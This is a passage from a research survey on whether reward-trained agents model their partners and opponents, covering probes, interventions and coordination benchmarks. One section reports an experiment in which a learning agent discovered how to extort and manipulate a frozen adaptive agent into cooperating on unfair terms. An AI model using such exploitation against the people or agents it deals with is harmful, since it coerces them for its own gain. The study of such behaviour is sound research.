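In a second invented example, an agent's partner is equally likely to be good at chopping or at serving. The pair delivers 10 soups an episode if the agent gives the partner the right job and 4 if it gives the wrong one. An agent that doesn't know the partner's strength averages 7 soups whichever job it assigns, while one that does know always gets 10, so the knowledge adds 3 soups an episode. If the agent cannot assign jobs, and nothing else it does should depend on the partner's strength, the knowledge adds nothing. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared these two situations in their kitchen experiments.

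In general, the value of knowing a partner's type θ is

E[max_a u(a, θ)] − max_a E[u(a, θ)]

where u is the reward from action a with that type of partner and E is the average over partners. The first term lets the agent choose its action after learning the type, and the second makes it choose beforehand. The difference is zero whenever the same action is best for everyone.

Partial knowledge helps too. An agent that identifies the partner's strength correctly 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 soups. But identifying it may take time, and if watching the partner loses the pair more than 3 soups, the agent does better to guess.

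The objective is "deliver soups" in every version of this example, but the value of a model ranges from 0 to 3. Gurney describes a real case at the low end. ASIST, a US defence research programme, built AI coaches with theory-of-mind abilities to support search-and-rescue teams. The coaches made useful contributions, but the teams could excel without much social interaction, so the coaches had little use for those abilities.

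### One bit per game

A model that would pay may still be hard to learn from wins and losses. The result of a game without draws carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the agent wins with probability p, the average information in a result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A win-or-loss result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the agent's probability of winning, p, is 0.5, about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. Results are least informative when the agent nearly always wins or nearly always loses. The results of a million games provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

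Some researchers and commentators have used this arithmetic to argue that reinforcement learning adds little to a language model. During pretraining, the model can learn from every word it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words before receiving a single mark of right or wrong. On this view, reinforcement learning can select and strengthen abilities that pretraining has produced, but the marks carry too little information to create many new ones. If that were right, training on a simple test would be unlikely to build a detailed model of people from nothing.

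Small advantages from adapting to other agents are slow to learn. Suppose that adapting to the opponent raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. An experimenter comparing the two ways of playing would need about 20,000 games with each before the difference reached twice its standard error. If adapting raised the chance to 60%, about 200 games with each would be enough.

But the limit applies to the information in the reward, and an agent also learns from what it observes. In a game of fifty moves, it sees every reply from its opponent. The result of the game determines whether training makes the agent's choices more or less likely, and the observations determine in which situations. Many systems also train a network to predict later observations or later estimates of success, which gives them feedback at every step. AlphaZero, for example, searched ahead at every move, and its network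 learned from the search results as well as the final score.

Reward also doesn't have to convey the facts about each new partner. In the soup example, it has to teach a general rule, such as "watch which job goes faster and assign that one". Picking one rule out of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits. Once the agent has learned the rule, it can learn about new partners by watching them, even after training has stopped. The number of bits per game therefore limits how fast reward alone can teach, but not how much the agent can represent. A few rewards could be enough to bring out what a pretrained model has already learned about people.

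### Simulations of when deeper reasoning spreads

Evolution also works with sparse feedback, since selection acts on overall success and doesn't correct individual beliefs. Researchers have simulated competition between agents that reason about others to different depths. They program this reasoning into the agents, so the simulations can show when it helps them compete but not whether training would produce it.

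In this literature, a zero-order agent predicts others from their past behaviour alone. A first-order agent also considers what others want and believe. A second-order agent, the top level of the five-level scale, also considers that others may be doing the same. De Weerd and colleagues (2013) tested such agents in rock-paper-scissors, two five-move variants of it and a bidding game. First-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents that reasoned less deeply, but third-order reasoning added little.

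The pattern differs in negotiation, where interests partly overlap. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017) studied bargaining between agents with incomplete information. First-order reasoning had limited benefit, but second-order reasoning helped a great deal because it let agents work out how to communicate their interests through their offers. People who bargained with these agents also used second-order reasoning when their partner was capable of it.

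The unpredictable negotiations that Gurney cites come from *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), in which agents traded coloured chips that they needed to cross a board. Two agents made competing offers to a third, which accepted the better one or neither. When the board, chips and destinations stayed the same from game to game, a zero-order agent could learn which offers succeeded, and reasoning about others brought little benefit. When all three changed every game, past offers were a poor guide, and an agent that could work out what the others needed scored higher. The scoring rule was the same in both cases, so this directly supports the view that the breadth of a task matters more than the simplicity of its objective.

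In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues let depth of reasoning evolve in the centipede game. Two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes most of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which doubles the pot. The split is 0.40 to 0.10 if the first player takes at once, and 6.40 to 1.60 if both players pass at all four steps. Each player does better by taking just before the other would, so perfectly rational players who reason backwards from the end would take at the first step. In experiments, people usually end the game somewhere in the middle.

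Each simulated player had a starting belief about when others would take and a fixed number of reasoning steps, from zero to four. At each step, a player could decide to take slightly earlier than it expected the other player to, though it sometimes made mistakes. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. With the settings that best matched human behaviour, players who reasoned about others came to dominate the population of 500. Two steps were the most common and four the least common, even though extra steps carried no penalty.

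These results depended on details of the model. When mistakes were very rare, selection favoured players who did no reasoning and took at once. Two other versions of the reasoning process fitted the human data best with zero or one steps of reasoning. When the pot did not grow, players without theory of mind were again the most common. Earlier models also gave differing results. Lenaerts and colleagues report that in an early model by Stahl, being smarter than others brought no advantage as long as one took the right action. They also describe the model in *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), which tested whether limits on this kind of reasoning might be adaptive, and in which deeper reasoners gained more from competitive games than from cooperative ones. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, however, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025)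 found that cooperation emerged when agents could infer which others were like themselves and cooperated with those.

In the centipede game, selection on payoff favoured reasoners whose beliefs about others were useful but false. They typically expected others to wait longer than they really did, and their reasoning then led them to stop earlier than that belief alone would suggest. Two players who both started out too optimistic about each other let the pot grow and earned more than two realists who stopped at the first step.

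## Reading other agents out of a network's internal state

The theorems imply that in some tasks a successful agent's memory must distinguish between kinds of partners. Researchers can check whether a trained network does this by recording its internal activity during play and trying to recover facts about the other player from the recording. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they fit after the agent is trained.

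### How a linear probe works

In the soup kitchen, the agent's recurrent state h is a list of 128 numbers. Only the experimenters know the partner's speed, and they take four steps to test whether h contains it.

1. They freeze the network so that the agent stops learning.
2. They run many episodes with partners of known speed and save the state from each one, labelled with that speed.
3. They fit a classifier that gives every possible speed k a score, s_k = w_k · h + b_k, and predicts the speed with the highest score.
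4. They measure how often it is right in episodes that they kept out of step 3.

Here w_k is a list of 128 weights, one for each number in the state, and b_k is a constant. Fitting the probe adjusts only these weights and constants. A weighted sum can't do much computing, so if the probe succeeds, the network has probably already put the information into a form that is easy to read out.

Probes can also predict a quantity, such as the total value of an opponent's cards. Researchers then usually report R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse.

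### What the accuracy has to beat

A probe's accuracy of 60% may be impressive or worthless, depending on the accuracy possible without using the network. Guessing among three equally common answers gives 33%, but if one answer is right 90% of the time, a probe can reach 90% by always giving it.

The network computes its state from what the agent has observed, so the state can't contain information about the partner that isn't in those observations. Fitting the same kind of probe to the raw observations shows whether the network has made the information easier to read. For an agent with memory, a fair comparison includes earlier observations as well as the current one.

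A third comparison is to run the same probe on an untrained network. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes its inputs and retains traces of earlier ones, and a probe may be able to recover a partner's speed from those traces. Only the accuracy above that level is due to training. Researchers also have to put each game entirely in either the probe's training set or its test set, because neighbouring moments of one game are almost identical and a probe could succeed by recognising the game.

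In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks on a flat surface. The reward was dense. At each of the 25 steps in an episode, the agents lost points for every landmark's distance from the nearest agent, and for collisions. Each agent saw where the landmarks and its two teammates were, but not where the teammates were going. The researchers fitted probes to predict which landmark each teammate would end up covering, but had the problem that some landmarks were the correct answer more often than others.

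With the standard training method, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict that agent's goal almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues therefore trained other agents while shuffling the order in which teammates appeared in the observations, which weakened these habits. Probes on the first layer of the new networks were right 50–70% of the time, where chance was 33%. Probes on the raw observations did worse, and probes on the agents' chosen actions were close to chance.

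The extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), puts the accuracy range at 55–80%. Accuracy was above chance even at the first step, possibly because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark. It never reached 100%, even at the end, when the teammates had nearly arrived. The paper attributes this to an agent needing to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which teammate is going to which of the others. This fits the theoretical point that an agent can ignore distinctions that make no difference to achieving its goals.

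Matiisen and colleagues then paired single agents with two "Sheldon" partners, each of which went straight to its own fixed landmark, leaving one landmark free. The agent with the 99% habit completed the task 78% of the time when its favourite landmark was free, and at most 5% of the time when a different one was free. With its usual teammates, it completed the task 48% of the time.

The 50–70% result came from different agents than the ones that failed so badly, so this failure does not show that readable goals are useless. The agents from shuffled training succeeded with Sheldons about 40% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the standard method, and their success depended much less on which landmark was free.

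### Partner speeds in the soup kitchen

Mon-Williams and colleagues went further by comparing agents trained under different conditions. The reward for each soup was much sparser than a penalty at every step, although agents could earn it several times in an episode and also received temporary bonuses early in training.

A partner's speed at a job was set by the number of steps it had to wait between actions. In training, the waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, chosen separately for preparing ingredients and for serving. In testing, they were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps, so some partners were faster or slower than any the agent had met.

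The agent's own wait was fixed at 2. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster, it learned a policy that ignored the partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn at all. The partner models in this experiment therefore depend on a setting where the partner's contribution mattered.

Across five small kitchens, the agents trained with varied partners earned more with the new partners than two comparison agents did. One comparison agent had no memory, and the other had memory but had trained with a single partner. The agents trained with varied partners were also better at giving each partner the job it was faster at.

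The researchers used probes to compare three kinds of recurrent agent. The diverse-partner agent had trained with many partners and could set their jobs. The single-partner agent could also set its partner's job but had trained with only one partner. The no-influence agent had trained with many partners but could not direct them, so the researchers switched the partner's job halfway through to let the agent see both of the partner's speeds.

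Each agent played with 46 partners in every kitchen, for 20 episodes per partner. At the start of an episode, probes on the agents' states did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three agents as they watched their partners, most for the diverse-partner agent and least for the no-influence agent.

The low result for the no-influence agent is the main support for the "only when it matters" in the paper's title, since a partner's speed is more useful to an agent that can act on it. The single-partner result is harder to explain. That agent had never needed to tell partners apart, yet its state contained more information about their speeds than the state of an agent that had met many partners. Some of what the probes recovered may be traces that any recurrent network keeps of its inputs. The researchers could have measured how much by probing an untrained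 network, but they used random numbers as their baseline.

The agents also saw different things. An agent that sets its partner's job determines which of the partner's skills it sees, and its internal state may record the job it chose. If it usually assigns fast servers to serving, a probe could predict the partner's serving speed from the recorded assignment. The agent would still need to notice something about its partner to assign the job well, but noticing that work is going slowly and switching the job could be enough.

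The test of the probes was also easier than the test of the agents. For every partner, the researchers fitted the probe on 16 of the 20 episodes and tested it on the other 4. The results therefore show that the state reflects the same partner's speed consistently across episodes, but not that a probe would work for speeds it wasn't fitted on.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested whether an agent could revise its estimate. They trained an agent in episodes where, half of the time, its partner changed partway through. They then tested it in 600-step episodes, replacing a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving with one that had the opposite skills at step 300. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested. The agent had kept the first partner mostly on preparing and moved the second mostly to serving. Its internal states also shifted from the region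 typical of episodes with the first kind of partner to the region typical of the second. An agent that had settled on one job assignment for the whole episode could not have done this.

In another variant, a "blind" agent received only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding, so it could not see its partner. The partners ranged from always competent to completely random at preparing ingredients. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

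Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents formed internal models of their partners, but these figures are soup counts, not probe results. The score of 1.08 is weak evidence about partner models, because a blind agent without memory can't keep track of the kitchen either. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant because it shows that experience with varied partners helped, though a routine that tolerates unreliable partners could also produce the gap.

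All these experiments used one game, in kitchens of at most 5 by 5 squares. There is good evidence that the agents can adapt to unfamiliar partners within that game. The evidence that they adapt by using a stored estimate of speed is indirect, because the researchers did not change the estimate to see how the agents would respond.

### Opponents' strategies and hidden cards

An opponent's strategy matters in competition, just as a partner's speed matters in the kitchen. Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a recurrent network on matching pennies in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*. In this game, two players each choose one of two pennies. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The objective is simple, but the feedback is dense because every round brings a win or a loss.

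The network's only inputs were its last choice and whether it had won. It trained against 310 programs from three classes, and its opponent changed every 150 rounds without notice. Some opponents repeated a fixed pattern, some looked for biases in the network's play, and others combined past choices and results using a formula.

A probe could identify the opponent's class with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds, about as long as the network took to adapt its play. The same probe still worked after the network had played hundreds of rounds against other opponents. An earlier conference abstract, *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (Ostrow, 2022), adds that readable information about the opponent and adaptive play emerged together during training.

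The network also did about as well against five unfamiliar classes of opponent as networks trained specifically on those classes. Ostrow and colleagues found that for 129 of the 193 unfamiliar opponents, the network's state was close to its state for some opponent from training. The network may often have been reusing strategies it had learned against training opponents.

Results from card games are less consistent. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) studied Skyjo, in which each player has a grid of twelve cards, mostly face down at first, and tries to finish with a low total. The baseline agent used MuZero, a DeepMind method that learns to predict the consequences of moves and searches ahead. It received a reward only at the end of the game, which makes this the clearest case of sparse reward among these studies. Haile fitted probes to the baseline's internal state using data from 150 games, but none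 predicted the total of the opponent's face-down cards with a positive R².

Haile's version, SkyNet, also learned to predict who would win and how the players would rank, and it took into account whose point of view it was evaluating. R² rose to 0.168, and at its best SkyNet won about three quarters of its games against the baseline. The extra predictions seem to have preserved some information that the final reward alone had not.

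The baseline's result is weaker evidence against opponent modelling than it first appears. In Skyjo, players don't know the values of their own face-down cards, so an opponent's behaviour can't reveal them. Their total depends on which cards remain in the deck, not on anything in the opponent's mind. The probes may also have been unreliable. They recovered the number of face-down cards from the same state with an R² of about 0.75, and that number alone should allow a rough guess at the total. For the difference in true scores, the baseline's R² was −1.06, which suggests the probes generalised poorly from one game to another.

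A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of a transformer network and poker, reports that small neural networks were more accurate as probes than linear classifiers. But *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which examines whether reward teaches agents to track a hidden state, reports nearly the same classification of its cases with either kind of probe.

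Indian Rummy is a better test, because the opponent knows its own thirteen cards and uses them to decide what to pick up and discard. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained an agent on wins and losses, with a bonus after each move for arranging its hand into valid groups. These bonuses add up to the difference between the final and starting hands, and they make the feedback dense without changing which strategy is best. Before reinforcement learning, the network had learned to imitate a program that tracks what its opponent picks up.

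Mohan's probe ranked the cards by how likely they were to be in the opponent's hand. The thirteen cards it ranked highest included 47.2% of the actual hand, or about six cards. Card counting, which treats every unseen card as equally likely, found 37.3%, or about five. Mohan concludes that the network had learned something from the opponent's behaviour.

That may be right, but the agent's input already listed the cards the opponent had taken from the open pile. A probe on those raw inputs might also have beaten card counting, and Mohan does not report one. Mohan also trained a version of the agent without the bonuses, and its win rate was up to 4.9 percentage points lower. The published probe results do not cover that version, so they don't show how much an agent rewarded only for winning would encode about its opponent.

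### Changing the state to see whether behaviour follows

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may never use it. The information might be a by-product of some other calculation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that readable information about the future in a language model may reflect anticipation, or may just be useful for what the model is predicting now. To investigate whether a network uses the information, researchers can change its internal state and check if its behaviour changes accordingly.

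Ostrow and colleagues did this with their pennies network. They calculated

s′ = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − Ws)

where s is the network's state, W contains the directions that the probe uses and Ws is the state's position along them. The target ĉ is a position typical of another opponent. The formula moves the state to that position and leaves everything else in it unchanged. The researchers had also checked that these directions did not feed straight into the network's choice of penny, so any effect had to pass through further processing.

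After the change, the network's winnings fell to the level of random play. This is the best causal evidence here that a reward-trained agent uses information about its opponent. The evidence would be stronger if the network had started playing the right strategy against the substitute opponent. General disruption of the network could also have lowered its winnings, and Ostrow and colleagues do not report a random change of the same size for comparison.

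A small 2026 experiment, Cao's *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, had a different outcome. Two agents had to reach separate goals through three corridors, and neither knew the other's goal. The agents received a penalty for colliding, though the write-up does not give the full reward rule. Cao trained a probe to predict the partner's corridor from the agent's state. The probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance level, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

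Cao then added the probe's direction for a chosen corridor to the agent's state during an episode. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next actions but did not change its longer-term behaviour. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, and that effect was 1.35 times as large.

The agent may not have used its partner's goal. Cao favors the explanation that the network did use it, but in a form spread over many numbers, so that the direction that best predicts the corridor is not the one that guides action. The probe may also have picked up the partner's position instead of its goal, since the partner may have been in or near its corridor by the fifth step and the network's state was laid out like the grid. Training a probe on the raw observations would help test this. Cao also cautions that the readable goal might be a side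 effect of shared weights, because both agents ran on the same network.

When an intervention fails, researchers need to know whether the method could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which researchers pushed a language model's state towards a different answer just as it was about to answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they treated their other results with this method as uninterpretable. When they replaced the entire state with one from elsewhere, the model next mentioned the option that went with the substituted state in 70% of cases, but its eventual answer almost never changed.

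The method that Cao adapted has worked on an agent's own plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the researchers added a signal meaning "never step here" to particular squares in the network's state, the route they could read from the network changed. The agent played alone, so the result shows only that this kind of editing can work in a network trained with reward.

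In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three language models that had received no training reward from the games they played. In simple repeated games, probes could recover an opponent's strategy from the models' internal states, but counting the opponent's moves in the prompt worked almost as well. For harder questions, such as which of two types the opponent belonged to, the probes did better than the same kind of predictor given the raw information, which stayed near chance.

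When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the states towards a different opponent strategy, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a version of poker, one model stayed at about 50%. The researchers also calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had responded optimally to the strategy that the probes recovered, so a model can contain a good estimate of its opponent and still use it poorly.

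Changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's internal representations may have little to do with its decisions. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models after reinforcement learning on board games. Training had reorganised how the middle layers represented whose turn it was, but altering that representation did not by itself determine the model's move.

### How high on the scale the findings reach

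| Study | When reward arrived | Level | Why not higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | At each soup, with early bonuses | 1 | Speed is a trait, and the partners had no hidden goals |
| Ostrow and colleagues | Every round | 1 | The network needed only the opponent's pattern of play |
| Matiisen and colleagues | Every step | 2, weakly | Guessing the nearest landmark may explain part of the accuracy |
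| Cao | Not fully stated | 2, weakly | The partner's position may give away its corridor |
| Mohan | Every move, plus the final result | 1 at most | The input showed which cards the opponent had taken |
| Haile, baseline | End of the game | 0 | The probes found no trace of the hidden cards |
| Sobotka and colleagues | No reward from these games | 1 | The models inferred strategies, types and cards |

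None of these studies tested whether a reward-trained agent represents another agent's false belief. The kitchen with a recipe panel could provide such a test, but the partner's belief about the recipe is usually correct, so a probe fitted to that belief could score well by decoding the recipe itself. Experimenters would have to test the probe on episodes in which the panel changed while the partner was too far away to see it.

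They could then alter the recovered belief and check whether the agent prepared for a different dish. Even that test might not distinguish a belief from a record of where the partner had been standing. Whiten's "intervening variable" proposal suggests also testing whether different reasons for the partner missing the change, such as distance, a wall or facing the other way, all affect the same part of the network's state. If they did, and altering that part changed several of the agent's responses at once, the case for level 3 would be much stronger.

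## Changing the partners and opponents to test what was learned

Researchers can also study an agent's behaviour without looking inside its network, by training it with one set of partners and testing whether its play changes to suit another. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, an agent learned Overcooked with 16 artificial partners of differing style and skill. Its test partners were a separate group that it had not played with before, but the same procedure had produced both groups, so the test partners were more like the training partners than people would be.

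If J(π, Q) is the average reward of policy π with partners drawn from group Q, the basic test compares J(π, Q_train) with J(π, Q_test). A small gap doesn't prove that the agent models its partners, because it may have a routine that works with nearly everyone. Changes in reward within an episode are better evidence. An agent that infers its partner's habits should improve as it sees more of them, while a fixed routine works as well in the first round as in the last. A large gap doesn't prove that the agent lacks a model of its partners either. It may understand what its partner is doing but fail because the scene is unfamiliar or it has forgotten something else.

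Behavioural tests work best for identifying causes. If researchers train two agents identically except for their partners, and only one adapts to unfamiliar agents, then the choice of training partners caused the difference. These tests can't show whether an agent models others' mental states or only their behaviour.

### Opponents that the agent has to identify

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with these payoffs in every round (the agent's own payoff comes first):

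| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so in any single round a player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. But if both players always cooperate, each earns 1 a round, compared with nothing if both always defect. Ordinary reinforcement learners that train against each other often end up defecting.

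Each learning agent's reward was its own payoff. This reward is simple but not sparse, since a payoff follows every round. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent received no label for its opponent, so it had to work out from the moves so far what kind of opponent it faced.

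Weis and colleagues trained some agents with a standard method that makes an action more likely when it leads to higher payoffs than expected. Other agents learned to predict the rest of the game, including the opponent's moves, and chose actions by simulating 15 rounds ahead. The predicting agents have a model of the opponent by design, so the standard agents are the better test of whether payoffs alone can produce one. Both kinds learned to cooperate with other learners.

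To find out why, the researchers first trained agents against only the random fixed strategies, then tested them against particular strategies. In each game, the agent started with no knowledge of its opponent and moved towards the best response over the rounds, while its weights stayed the same. A routine that plays the same way against every opponent can't do this. The agents reached level 1 on the five-level scale, since they responded to an opponent's pattern of play. The fixed strategies had no goals or beliefs, so the agents had nothing more to model.

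The learning agents ended up defecting against each other instead of cooperating when the researchers made either of two changes to the mixed training. In one version, the researchers told the agent at the start of each game whom it faced, by giving it the fixed strategy's probabilities or, for another learner, a row of zeros. In the other, agents played only against other learners.

An agent that knows from the start that it is facing another learner has no reason to watch that opponent and adjust, and Weis and colleagues argue that cooperation grew out of this adjustment. That would explain why the extra information did harm. The version without fixed strategies is a slightly less controlled comparison for the predicting agents, because the researchers also had to remove those strategies from the games used for the networks' initial training in prediction.

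### How one agent learned to extort another

Extortion, a kind of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012, explains why adjustment matters. Suppose, for illustration, that an extortioner always defects after its opponent defects, and cooperates 75% of the time after its opponent cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in about 0.75y of them. Their average payoffs per round are then

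extortioner: 2y − 0.75y = 1.25y

opponent: 2(0.75y) − y = 0.5y

The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 0.5 a round instead of the 0 it would get by always defecting. But the extortioner always earns two and a half times as much as its opponent. When the opponent always cooperates (y = 1), the extortioner gets 1.25 a round, more than the 1 that each would earn if both always cooperated. If the extortioner returns cooperation with probability q, the opponent earns (2q − 1)y, so an extortioner that returns it less than half the time gives its opponent no reason to cooperate.

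Weis and colleagues next froze the weights of an agent that had learned to adapt, though it still adjusted its play within each game. They then trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the payoffs.

The predicting version of the extortioner earned about 0.9 a round and the standard version about 1.25, so only the standard version did better than a fair partner could have. Its play was irregular, and the researchers suspect it had found a complicated strategy aimed at this particular victim's weaknesses.

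When two predicting extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they kept cooperating. Pairs of standard extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

Learned extortion is manipulation in the sense that it exploits the victim's reasoning. It depends on the victim's ability to adjust, since constant defection would earn more reward against an opponent whose rate of cooperation never changed. The irregular strategy is the clearest case, if it really did work through quirks in the other network. But extortion doesn't give the victim false beliefs. The victim correctly learns that cooperating earns more reward than defecting, much as a shopkeeper may conclude that paying off a protection racket is cheaper than refusing, and most people would call that coercion.

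The extortioner may not have had much of a model of its opponent, though. It played the same frozen opponent in every game, so it never had to tell opponents apart, and it could have learned by trial and error which moves made this one give in. The experiment does establish that the agent needed no separate reward for influencing the other player. It learned to do so by maximising its own payoff, once it had an opponent that could be influenced.

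### Kitchens and card games

Researchers began to vary training partners because self-play agents did badly with people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the Overcooked kitchens to demonstrate this problem in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Their agents earned 20 points for each soup, plus bonuses for earlier steps. The bonuses shrank to zero during training. Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained in a population whose members learned together. Both kinds did very well when paired with agents like themselves.

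For comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained other agents alongside a crude imitation of human play, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They paired each of 60 people with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the remaining two.

The self-play agents' mistakes show what they had come to expect. In one kitchen they used only the upper pot, and waited for somebody to deliver its soup while their human partner was filling the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they expected everyone to move around the ring in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Some people adapted by learning the agents' habits and staying out of their path.

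Such expectations do less harm in a contest. When the players' interests are opposed and the agent has prepared for its opponent's best play, an opponent's mistake can only help it. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the agent expects 8 points with an ideal partner but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

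Carroll and colleagues also considered a rival explanation, that the erratic imitation had merely exposed the agents to more situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens. Later work has given the explanation more support than they expected. When Gessler and colleagues tried the 2019 agents, putting plates on several counters made them stall even in the simplest kitchen, where they stood in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. Jha and colleagues later trained agents by self-play across many generated kitchens, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested, and found that these agents worked well with people.

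Self-play had similar trouble in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order on five coloured stacks, for at most 25 points. They rely on hints from one another, which self-play agents easily turn into private codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means the partner should play its leftmost card, whatever its colour.

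*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) measured the drop in performance when agents from separate training runs are paired, a test known as cross-play. An agent that can't cooperate with another agent trained the same way is unlikely to cooperate with people. The paper's remedy, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game to stop agents from building conventions on arbitrary labels such as colours. This only partly solved the problem. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi averaged 23.98 points with copies of themselves and 17.36 in cross-play. Agents from the simplest version of off-belief learning, which uses no conventions, averaged 20.52 with copies and 20.41 in cross-play.

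Those agents play well with unfamiliar partners because they have no private code, not because they recognise their partners' codes, so their small gap isn't evidence that they model their partners. Paired with a program that imitates human play, they averaged 13.10 points, compared with 12.18 for the Other-Play agents. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tests a recent variant in which AI coding agents write programs that play Hanabi with independently written partners, and every partner receives the same conventions beforehand. Good scores in that test would show that the programs follow a convention well, since they don't have to discover one.

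In Overcooked, researchers have more often kept the conventions and exposed the agent to many of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) took this approach and tested its agent with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, where it scored higher on average than an expert human partner. Ordinary self-play produced a convention that suited only about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found that practice with varied, imperfect partners helps agents work with people, although they still generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents.

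*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied partners and kitchens together. The agent trained in computer-generated kitchens with six partners, each saved at an early, a middle and a late stage of its own training. In two kitchens that the agent had never seen, 73 people played short games with it and with five rival agents. The agent earned the most with these players, and they rated it the most adaptable.

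The researchers also used a simpler task, in which two agents earn reward by standing on the same one of two goals. Agents that had trained by self-play with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as the agent that had also trained with varied partners. So training on a wide range of situations, which helps a lot in Overcooked, did not stop these agents from forming private conventions.

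Zhang and colleagues looked for adaptation by comparing the agent's choices in the same situation with different partners. In one example, the agent stood between two pots, holding an onion. With a well-trained partner, it used the nearer pot, apparently counting on the partner to add another onion. With a poorly trained partner, it used the pot that needed only one more onion, which guaranteed at least one soup. This response to the partner's skill is again level 1.

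The agent learned this with both a reward for soup and an extra objective of predicting the next state of the kitchen, which depends on what the partner does. It is therefore a hybrid under the earlier classification. It performed worse without the prediction objective. The self-play agents in the comparison lacked both that objective and the varied partners, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

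### Tests of what others see and know

None of the partners so far had beliefs that an agent needed to track. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) came closer to requiring this, with a grid-world version of the chimpanzee experiment. A subordinate agent gained 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent could see. It also lost 0.1 points per step, so nearly all the reward came at the end.

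After 20 million steps, the best of four versions took the unseen food in about 93% of cases and left the visible food alone in about 99%. It saw the grid and chose its moves relative to its own position and heading. The others differed only in how they encoded vision and movement, and one of them took the unseen food a third of the time.

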